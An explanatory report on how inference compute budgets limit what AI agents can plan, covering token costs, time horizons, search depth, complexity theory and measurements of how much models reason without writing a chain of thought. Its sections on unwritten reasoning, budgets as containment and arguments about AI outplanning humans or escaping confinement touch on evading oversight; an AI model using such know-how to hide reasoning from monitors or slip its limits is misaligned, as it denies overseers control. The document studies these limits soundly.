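# Compute budgets as a limit on what AI systems can plan and solve in a single deployment

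## What is a compute budget, and what is a single deployment?

A compute budget is a cap on the computation that an AI system may use while it works. It can be set in arithmetic operations, amount of text, money or time. Its size affects which problems the system can solve and how far ahead it can plan. Some people argue that a system is safe if its budget is too small to carry out a harmful plan, whatever it might attempt. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what the budget covers.

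The compute budget in this report covers inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute. This is the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it. It is separate from training compute, which the developer used to make the model.

### From tokens to operations, dollars and hours

A language model is a large neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The network computes the next token from the text so far, the software around it adds that token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run through all the network's layers is called a forward pass. It produces one token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, one after another.

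The amount of computation in a pass depends mainly on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of how much text the world's AI chips can produce. A model with N active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, needs about 2N operations per token. Many current models send each token through only part of the network. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token.

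That figure is a minimum because the model also has to relate each new token to the text before it, through a mechanism called attention. The computation attention requires for each new token grows in proportion to the length of that text.

Suppose now that Kimi K2.6 writes one million tokens in a single stretch. Using the price and speed that Epoch AI gives for it, and leaving out attention and the charge for text the model reads, the conversion goes like this:

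| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000,000 × 2 × 32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Money | 1 million tokens at $4.00 per million | $4 |
| Time | 1,000,000 ÷ 35 tokens per second | about 8 hours |

The arithmetic alone would take far less than eight hours. Epoch AI rates a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips at 720 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, fast enough to finish it in under a tenth of a second. But every token depends on the one before it, so the passes have to happen in sequence. At each step the chips must also fetch weights from memory, which takes longer than the multiplying. Providers compensate by using each fetch to serve many users. When reading an input, however, the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

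Training a model takes far more compute than any one task it later performs. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* takes 10 trillion tokens as the typical size of a training set. On those figures, training a model takes as much compute as using it for thirty million tasks of a million tokens each. The developer uses that compute before anyone sets a compute budget in the sense used here.

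### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it take repeated turns. In a typical turn, the model writes some reasoning (its chain of thought) and then a command, such as one to test a piece of code. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

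All of this accumulates in the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how tool results, reasoning and messages fill the context window until the agent reaches the limit. Performance declines before then, because a model recalls details less accurately as the window holds more text.

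The growing context also explains why agents use so many tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested recent models at the UK's AI Security Institute with much larger budgets than usual. One of their benchmarks was SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks on which evaluators usually stop an agent after at most 250 turns. The team converts that limit to about 16 million tokens of input, output and reasoning combined, or 64,000 tokens a turn. An agent rarely writes that much between two commands, so most of it is presumably old text that the model is processing again.

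When the window fills, the scaffold can apply compaction, which replaces the earlier turns with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it once the context passed 130,000 tokens, about 65 percent of the smallest window among their models. AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software, lists other methods, including deleting old tool results and trimming the message history. Compaction lets an agent work far beyond the length of its window, but it can lose details that a later turn needs. If the default summary does so, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own instructions for the summary.

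### One forward pass, one run, one deployment

Limits on computation apply at three levels, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The lowest level is the single forward pass. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can do before it outputs a token, however hard that token is. If a problem needs more steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue in later passes. A larger budget allows more passes but doesn't make each pass deeper.

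A run is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task. It ends when the agent submits its work, stops, or uses up its budget, which may be a cap on tokens, turns or time. The context window also limits a run, though compaction loosens that limit.

A single deployment is one system working on one or more tasks under one allocation of resources. It may contain many runs. For example, a company might give an agent $2,000 to clear a backlog of 200 software bugs. Each bug might take one run or several, and the agent might save notes in a file for use in the next run. The whole effort is one deployment with a budget of $2,000, even if each run is limited to $10.

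A deployment can have a much larger token budget than a single run. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 10 million tokens per run. They gave each model five runs at each of 12 problems under each of two test conditions. Under one condition, a model could therefore use up to 600 million tokens across its 60 runs, which is 60 times the limit for a single run.

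Within a deployment, serial scaling puts more compute into one longer run, while parallel scaling spreads it over several separate runs. In the earlier example, a single run of a million tokens takes eight hours and costs $4. Ten simultaneous runs of 100,000 tokens each cost the same in total but finish in about 48 minutes. However, each of the ten runs starts from scratch and cannot build on what the others find.

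Some work is easier to split up than other work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives two contrasting examples. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, so many people or many runs could share them. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up because each repair may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

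### Capability curves and time horizons

A capability curve plots a system's score against the inference compute it was allowed. To draw one, McFadyen and colleagues note for each run i its final score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ at which the run first reached that score. The run then contributes

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is the number of tokens used so far. The curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the runs.

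Suppose an agent attempts the same problem five times. It solves the problem after 200,000 tokens in one run, 600,000 in another and 3 million in a third, and never solves it in the other two. Its success rate is then 20 percent with a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, 40 percent with 600,000 and 60 percent with 3 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 500,000 tokens would report a score of 20 percent, and readers could not tell from that score that more tokens would have tripled it. Most tests of agents still produce a single score like this, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) has complained.

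Curves drawn this way somewhat overstate how often a model solves a task. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, a run could submit many answers and got credit if any of them was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In runs where the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks when the team counted only the first or the last answer. A user with no answer key may see similarly lower solve rates.

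The time horizon measures something else, the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and it does so in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the version now in common use. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. The tasks ranged in length from 1 second to 30 hours. Among them were picking out a shell script in a list of four files (3 seconds), writing a program to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and a specialised job of speeding up trading software (8 hours). AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

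p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half.

Using natural logarithms, the formula predicts that an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 will succeed on 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

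An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also be much more likely to complete some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

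The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

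A time horizon also depends on a compute budget. METR runs an agent six times on each task under a limit on tokens and time, and afterwards checks whether the token limit was high enough. The result applies to a model with a particular scaffold and budget, and a smaller budget could shorten the same model's time horizon.

### Why no single unit will do

Tokens are the most convenient unit for a budget, and most of the experiments use them. But a token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model, and a token at the end of a long context takes more than one at the start. Epoch AI points out in a comparison of model designs that even the number of active parameters can be misleading, because the total number determines how much data the chips must fetch from memory. A token count also leaves out the computation done by the agent's tools, such as a day-long simulation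 that the agent starts with one short command.

A budget in dollars can cover those other costs and makes it possible to compare an agent with a human worker. But prices include the seller's profit and change for commercial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that $300 a day pays for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the text those models read. The same sum therefore buys very different amounts of work depending on the model and the month.

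Clock time matters to anyone who needs an answer by a deadline or hopes to notice an agent's misbehaviour before the agent finishes. It depends heavily on the hardware and on how the provider runs it. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost of each token and the speed at which one user's tokens arrive, so the same million tokens can cost more if they are delivered faster. For much the same reason, METR does not publish the exact time its agents take.

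Converting between the units takes some guesswork. Evaluators have set time limits of up to 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. To express the longest limit in tokens, McFadyen and colleagues counted how many tokens their own agents used in the first 3.3 hours of a run. The count was about 7.3 million, and it would have been higher on faster servers.

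## Why does limited computation restrict planning?

Planning means choosing an action by working out what it could lead to, and it becomes expensive because possibilities multiply. An agent with b options at every step faces b² sequences of two steps, b³ of three, and b^d of d steps. To compare them all, it has to evaluate about

N = b^d

outcomes. A budget of N evaluations therefore buys a depth of

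d = log N ÷ log b.

The number of steps a system can search ahead grows only with the logarithm of its compute. With ten options per step, a billion evaluations (10⁹) are enough to check every sequence of nine steps. A thousand times more compute allows 10¹² evaluations, which extends the search to twelve steps.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates how many possibilities a chess machine would have to examine to plan ahead. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give a billion. A machine that evaluated a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes per move to look that far ahead, and Shannon still expected it to play weakly. Following every line to the end of a 40-move game would mean examining 10¹²⁰ variations.

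| Options per step | Depth with 10⁹ evaluations | Depth with 10¹² evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 25.2 |

A language-model agent can make far fewer evaluations. If it writes 1,000 tokens to evaluate each possible plan, a run of a million tokens covers 1,000 plans, which is every three-step plan with ten options at each step. That run costs $4 at the price given earlier for Kimi K2.6, so a billion evaluations would cost $4 million. Agents that complete long tasks therefore can't be doing so by evaluating every possible plan.

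### Planning further on the same budget

An agent can plan further ahead by considering fewer options, as the table shows. If its judgement is good enough to discard seven out of ten options at each step, it can look almost 19 steps ahead with a billion evaluations, instead of nine. Strong chess players do this. Shannon cites an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud over a position. One of them examined 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing a move.

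Shannon proposed that a chess program should do the same, following up checks, captures and threats while ignoring most other moves. He also warned that such a program could too early discard a move that leaves a piece open to capture, which looks bad at first sight but is often very strong. Small errors of this kind add up over a long plan. If an agent keeps the right option 95 percent of the time at each step, it keeps every step of the best 19-step plan only about 38 percent of the time, though it may still find another plan that is nearly as good.

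Subgoals can save even more computation. An 18-step plan with ten options per step requires 10¹⁸ evaluations. If the agent knows a state that the plan should pass through halfway, it can search for two nine-step plans instead, which requires 2 × 10⁹ evaluations, or 500 million times fewer. Splitting a plan of d steps, with b options per step, into k equal parts reduces the number of evaluations to k × b^(d/k). If the parts stay the same length as plans get longer, a plan twice as long requires only twice as many evaluations.

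*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes this fall from exponential to linear growth, which occurs under certain assumptions. The planner first solves a simplified version of the problem and then fills in the details. This works well if filling in the details doesn't undo what the simplified plan achieved. For example, when a robot has to move boxes between rooms, the planner can ignore the doors at first because the robot can open them on the way. But if the task includes closing a particular door, the planner can't ignore that door, because the robot may need a route to it. Knoblock wrote a program that finds suitable simplifications for each problem, and it greatly reduced search in several test domains. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* also reports results from domains that don't strictly meet the assumptions.

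An agent doesn't have to be sure of its subgoal. It could try a thousand candidate midpoints for the 18-step plan and still use only 2 × 10¹² evaluations. But if no workable plan passes through any of them, the search will use all of those evaluations and fail.

An agent can also act before it has a complete plan. If it has ten options at each step, planning a hundred steps in advance would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Looking nine steps ahead, taking one step, observing the result and planning again would take only 10¹¹ evaluations over the same hundred steps. However, a nine-step search will miss an irreversible mistake whose damage only appears on the twelfth step.

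### Judgement as planning paid for in advance

Any search that stops early needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. In the game of Nim, in which players take matches from piles, a simple formula identifies exactly which positions are won. Shannon pointed out that a machine with that formula plays perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nobody has such a formula for chess, so he suggested a rough one that counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. A program has to search less when its formula is more accurate.

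Shannon set the weights by hand. He thought a program might adjust them based on the results of its own games, though the methods he knew seemed impractical. Later programs learned to evaluate positions in much this way. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network on games it played against itself, until the network could estimate from a position alone who was likely to win and which moves were worth examining.

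Training a game-playing network amounts to planning in advance. The training games explore what follows from many positions, and the network's weights store a compressed version of the results. Suppose a learned evaluation makes a three-step search as good as a nine-step search with a crude formula. Each decision then takes a thousand evaluations instead of a billion. If training used as much compute as 10¹⁵ evaluations, the program saves that much after about a million decisions, and every copy of it benefits from the same training.

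A cap on inference compute doesn't count the work done in training, so two systems with the same budget can plan to very different depths, depending on how good their learned judgement is. Training gives a language model a sense of which next steps are promising, but there are limits to what it can work out in one forward pass and to how far training can replace inference. Learned judgement is also less dependable in situations unlike those in training, and there the agent has to fall back on search.

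### What complexity theory proves about planning

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) examines whether a cleverer method could solve all planning problems with little computation, using a simple model called STRIPS. The model describes the world as a list of conditions, such as "block A is on the table", that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to the goals.

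Bylander proved that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem (n² or n³, say), however long it takes. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

Planning is difficult because n conditions produce 2ⁿ states, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long. Bylander describes a method that uses little memory to decide whether a plan exists. It splits the plan in half, then splits the halves, and so on, much like the subgoals above. But the state at each midpoint is unknown, so the method tries every possible state, which takes an enormous amount of time.

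Planning can be shown to be as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating calculations into planning problems, with three actions for each kind of step the computer can take. A plan exists exactly when the calculation ends with the answer yes. A planner that solved every such problem quickly could therefore predict the result of any calculation that fits in a limited memory, even one that takes exponentially long to run.

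Simplifying the actions doesn't help much, because the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander left open exactly how hard it is when both limits are one, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies that case. He also found some easy cases. To rearrange stacks of blocks, for example, an agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. That takes at most two moves per block and almost no search. But finding the shortest way to rearrange them is hard.

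Bylander's results depend on the assumption that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, which he noted nobody had proved. The related P versus NP question, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Its author believes that P and NP differ, but adds that this could be true even if existing solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about well.

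Theorems about the hardness of planning concern the worst cases. Bylander mentions that, in his other work, most planning problems drawn from certain distributions could be solved efficiently. Hardness results also often apply only to exact or optimal answers. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. The essayist Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have solved it exactly for up to 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route within 0.05 percent of the optimum for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. Planning programs have had similar successes, some by turning a problem into a logical formula with more than a million variables and solving that.

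Theorems about growth also don't determine how much computation a problem of a particular size requires. When Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, they showed that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a function of an n × n table of numbers, grows faster than any power of n. That result alone doesn't establish how many operations a particular table requires.

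The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that people who ask for optimal solutions often run into hard instances in practice. An agent that can accept a decent plan usually has a much easier task than one that needs the best plan.

### When is more thinking worth the cost?

In classical economics, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. No real agent can do this in a complicated world, because working out the answer takes time. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing instead, in which an agent stops searching once it finds an option that meets a preset standard. Satisficing describes much of what people and firms do, but Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it didn't lead to a general account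 of how to design a limited agent.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good called the classical ideal Type I rationality and defined Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A Type II chess player would examine whichever moves lead to the best choice in the time available. But the player first has to work out which moves those are, and this can be harder than choosing a move.

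Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by judging the agent's program as a whole. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility when M runs program l in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

A bounded-optimal program does as well as any program could on its machine, once the effects of its slowness are counted. A program that finds perfect chess moves but runs out of time and loses every game is not bounded-optimal. The best program for a small computer may be very different from the best program for a large one. A given machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best, though finding it may be very difficult.

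A small example of theirs shows how much the time limit matters. An agent has three procedures for making a decision:

- a quick one that takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2
- a medium one that takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5
- a slow one that takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7

If the agent is certain to have ten seconds, it should use the slow procedure. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slow procedure has only a 30 percent chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.21 on average. The medium procedure has a 50 percent chance and is worth 0.25 on average.

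An agent can also decide as it goes along whether to keep thinking. The researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a rule for this, based on the value of computation. If the agent considers just one more computation c before it acts, the rule comes to

value of c = (expected value of the best action after c) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of c).

The agent keeps computing if some computation has a positive value, and otherwise it acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition of this value, which also covers any further computations that the first might lead to.

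Suppose an agent is choosing between two ways to repair a program. It estimates that plan A is worth $10 and plan B $8. A test would reveal whether B is worth $14 or $2, which are equally likely. After the test, the agent would choose B if it is worth $14 and A if B is worth only $2, for an average of $12. The test therefore adds $2. If tokens cost $4 per million, the test is worth running if it uses fewer than 500,000 tokens. If the test could only show that B is worth $9 or $7, the agent would choose A either way, so the test would be worthless.

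Limited computation tends to restrict how many steps ahead a system plans. With ten options per step, planning ten steps ahead instead of nine requires nine billion more evaluations, which are justified only if the extra step improves the decision enough. Planning further makes sense when more is at stake. An agent with $2,000 for 200 bugs may spend $2 on most of them and several hundred dollars on one, so the average budget per decision is a poor guide to how much planning goes into the most important one.

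An agent should stop computing once no further computation is worth the resources it would use, but applying this rule perfectly would defeat its purpose. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable, and that an agent may do better by not trying. Rough estimates that look only one computation ahead can still work better than having no rule. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to reasoning in language models.

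### Does complexity limit a superintelligence?

Some critics of AI risk argue that hard problems would limit even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, writes that such a system faces intractable problems just as people do, and that cleverness doesn't remove them. He suggests deliberately using such problems to contain AI systems, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

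According to Gwern, the reasoning behind arguments of this kind is that most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. On this reasoning, even the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, gain only slightly more and have little additional effect on the world.

The search formula supports this only if the number of options per step stays at ten, in which case a thousand times more compute adds only three steps. A system whose judgement cuts the options to three can plan almost ten steps further with the same compute. Adding compute is therefore a poor way to increase depth, but the formula sets no limit on how much depth better judgement can add, and better judgement is a large part of what people mean by superintelligence.

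Gwern disputes almost every step of the argument, starting with the claim that the tasks are hard in the relevant sense, because an agent rarely needs an exact solution to the worst case. The inference that small advantages have small effects is also weak. Based on their ratings, the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is the chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. It would do so without searching chess to the end, which neither player could do.

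Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, applies the same thought to a conflict between humans and machines. To win, the machines would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people. They wouldn't have to solve every hard problem efficiently. A system could fall far short of the godlike powers of calculation that Adams makes a good case against and still plan better than all its competitors.

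Cryptography is the best example of limited computation putting a problem out of reach. Its designers look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and an almost correct key is useless. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, yet the codes remain unbroken. But Gwern points out that intelligence agencies have usually obtained secrets without breaking the encryption, for example by stealing keys, exploiting faulty software or tampering with hardware.

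Ramez Naam has used complexity to argue that AI systems can't rapidly improve themselves. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of how intelligent it is, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Computing power might be fixed for an AI permanently confined to one computer, though Gwern doubts that a very intelligent one would stay confined. Developers who cap a system's compute are trying to create this situation. If the cap holds, the important question is how well the system plans on that budget compared with people who can spend weeks on a problem, and complexity theory isn't enough to determine the answer.

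## How much can a model work out without writing its reasoning down?

A language model can do some reasoning within a forward pass, but longer calculations have to continue in text. How much it can work out without text matters for safety, because people can read a model's text much more easily than its internal numbers.

### Why a forward pass has a fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its context, and each layer updates every list using what the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. The layer handles all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel calculations but no sequential steps. As a result, information travels at most L steps in one pass through a network of L layers (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*).

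The number of layers limits how many steps a calculation can take in sequence before the model writes a token, even though later passes can use numbers left over from earlier ones. Layer 41, for example, can use only what layer 40 produced, in the current pass or an earlier one. Results move up through the layers, and only the token the model has just written returns from the top to the bottom. Each written token therefore gives the calculation another trip through the whole network. With 60 layers and 1,000 written tokens, a calculation can pass through up to 60,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 for an immediate answer.

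Suppose the input lists 1,000 people and who keeps each person's spare key, and the question is who you reach by starting from Ann and following the list for 200 steps. In the simplest method, one layer finds that Bob has Ann's key, the next finds that Carol has Bob's, and so on. A 60-layer network can do 60 look-ups this way before it has to answer. If the model can write down each name as it finds it, every pass starts from the latest name, and the model reaches the answer in 200 passes.

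A network can sometimes carry out more reasoning steps in one pass than it has layers. If one layer computes where everyone's chain leads after two steps, the next layer can combine pairs of these results to cover four steps, and the one after that eight. About eight layers would then be enough for 200 look-ups. The network has to learn this shortcut in training, and it works only if the calculation for each entry can draw on the others.

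### What written tokens add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, study which problems no such shortcut can solve. Their earlier work showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

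Most theorists assume that several complexity classes that contain TC⁰ are strictly larger than it. If so, no transformer can solve certain sequential problems at every input length without writing out intermediate steps. One such problem is running an arbitrary finite-state machine, a simple device that changes state with each symbol it reads. Another is deciding whether one point can be reached from another by following one-way links, a more general version of the key puzzle.

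To find out what writing adds, let t(n) be the number of tokens that a transformer may write before it answers, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can then solve. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, up to logarithmic factors on the right,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

A model that writes t tokens of reasoning can do at least as much computation as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, does in about t steps. For an input of length n, those tokens can't replace many more than t² + n² steps.

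| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those solvable with memory that grows as log n |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, and possibly somewhat more |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |

The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about ten, so for an input of 1,000 tokens, writing ten tokens of reasoning adds little, loosely speaking, to what a model can solve, while writing a thousand can add a lot. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which logarithmically many tokens would help. Even polynomially many tokens wouldn't let a model solve all the planning problems that Bylander studied, unless P equals PSPACE.

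These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't reveal the length at which a particular network fails. They also concern the hardest inputs, and a transformer might still get most inputs right. He and colleagues address this second gap by defining the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on typical inputs:

ceiling = max over circuits C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

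where x is a random input and y(x) its correct answer. Running a transformer a fixed number of times still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, so it can't beat the ceiling however it was trained.

He et al. trained small transformers, most with four layers, on a task that resembles tracking five cups through 8 to 128 shuffles, where the cups can end up in any of 60 arrangements. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that text before the answer. Models without any written steps solved only short sequences, although deeper networks could solve longer ones.

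The team also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, which shows how much those models relied on writing. Nobody knows how much competition mathematics a network could do without writing its reasoning down, so a better network might rely on writing less.

### Three minutes of unwritten reasoning

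In June 2026 a group including researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Think Fast*, which measures this limit in real models. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Think Fast* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from reasoning in text before they answered. Many questions allowed only a one-token answer.

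The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve that Kwa and colleagues used for software tasks to estimate each model's 50 percent time horizon without chain of thought. Task length again meant how long a human would take, here with a calculator, pencil and paper. The team used measured human times or small trials for some benchmarks and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

A second scale measures each question's difficulty by the length of the shortest successful chain of thought in eight attempts by o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. This scale doesn't depend on how long people take to answer.

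Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. It could therefore answer immediately, and be correct half the time, on questions for which o3-mini had to write more than a thousand words. This horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. Horizons with written reasoning doubled about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the progress began to come from written reasoning.

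The three-minute figure is uncertain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. It also mixes reasoning with memory, since some questions test facts, and a model may instantly recall what a person has to work out. However, answering immediately is unusual for a model trained to reason first, and better prompting might raise its score. Ward and colleagues regard the horizon as a lower bound on what a model can do without writing. They expected it to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continued.

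### GPT-6 Astra and the end of the scale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Days later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported the model's results on 37 of the same benchmarks, about 29,000 questions in all. Researchers instructed Astra to put its final answer in the first token, and it used no reasoning tokens. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points.

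The gains were very uneven, as these results show:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min (17–41 min) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% | 6 min (3 min–1.6 h) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min (1.3–1.7 min) |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min (50 s–2.1 min) |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 s (14–23 s) |
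| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 s (7–25 s) |

Astra was 100 percent accurate on chains of up to ten look-ups, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5. Large language models commonly have several dozen layers, so ten look-ups are probably well below the limit this sets.

The benchmarks were hard to combine into one horizon because the suite was nearly too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37. Estimating the horizon, the question length at which a model succeeds half the time, requires longer questions that the model mostly fails, and the suite has few of them. A curve fitted to only the 31 short-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. Taken literally, the curve predicts that Astra would solve a third of all 32-hour problems without writing down its reasoning.

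The researchers considered this implausible and added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assuming Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. They thought the true value was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those benchmarks contain the tasks Astra does best.

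A reader of the post questioned the assumption of zero scores, since the fitted curve implied scores above zero. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to saturated tasks isn't informative either, and that Astra already fails on much shorter puzzles. The estimate depends heavily on their assumption. It is 1.6 hours with a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with twenty imaginary benchmarks that start at one hour. The suite is therefore better evidence that Astra's horizon is longer than several minutes than that it is shorter than an hour.

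The 80 percent horizon changes much less when the imaginary benchmarks are included, rising from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes. Without writing its reasoning down, then, Astra is reliable only on tasks that take people a minute or two.

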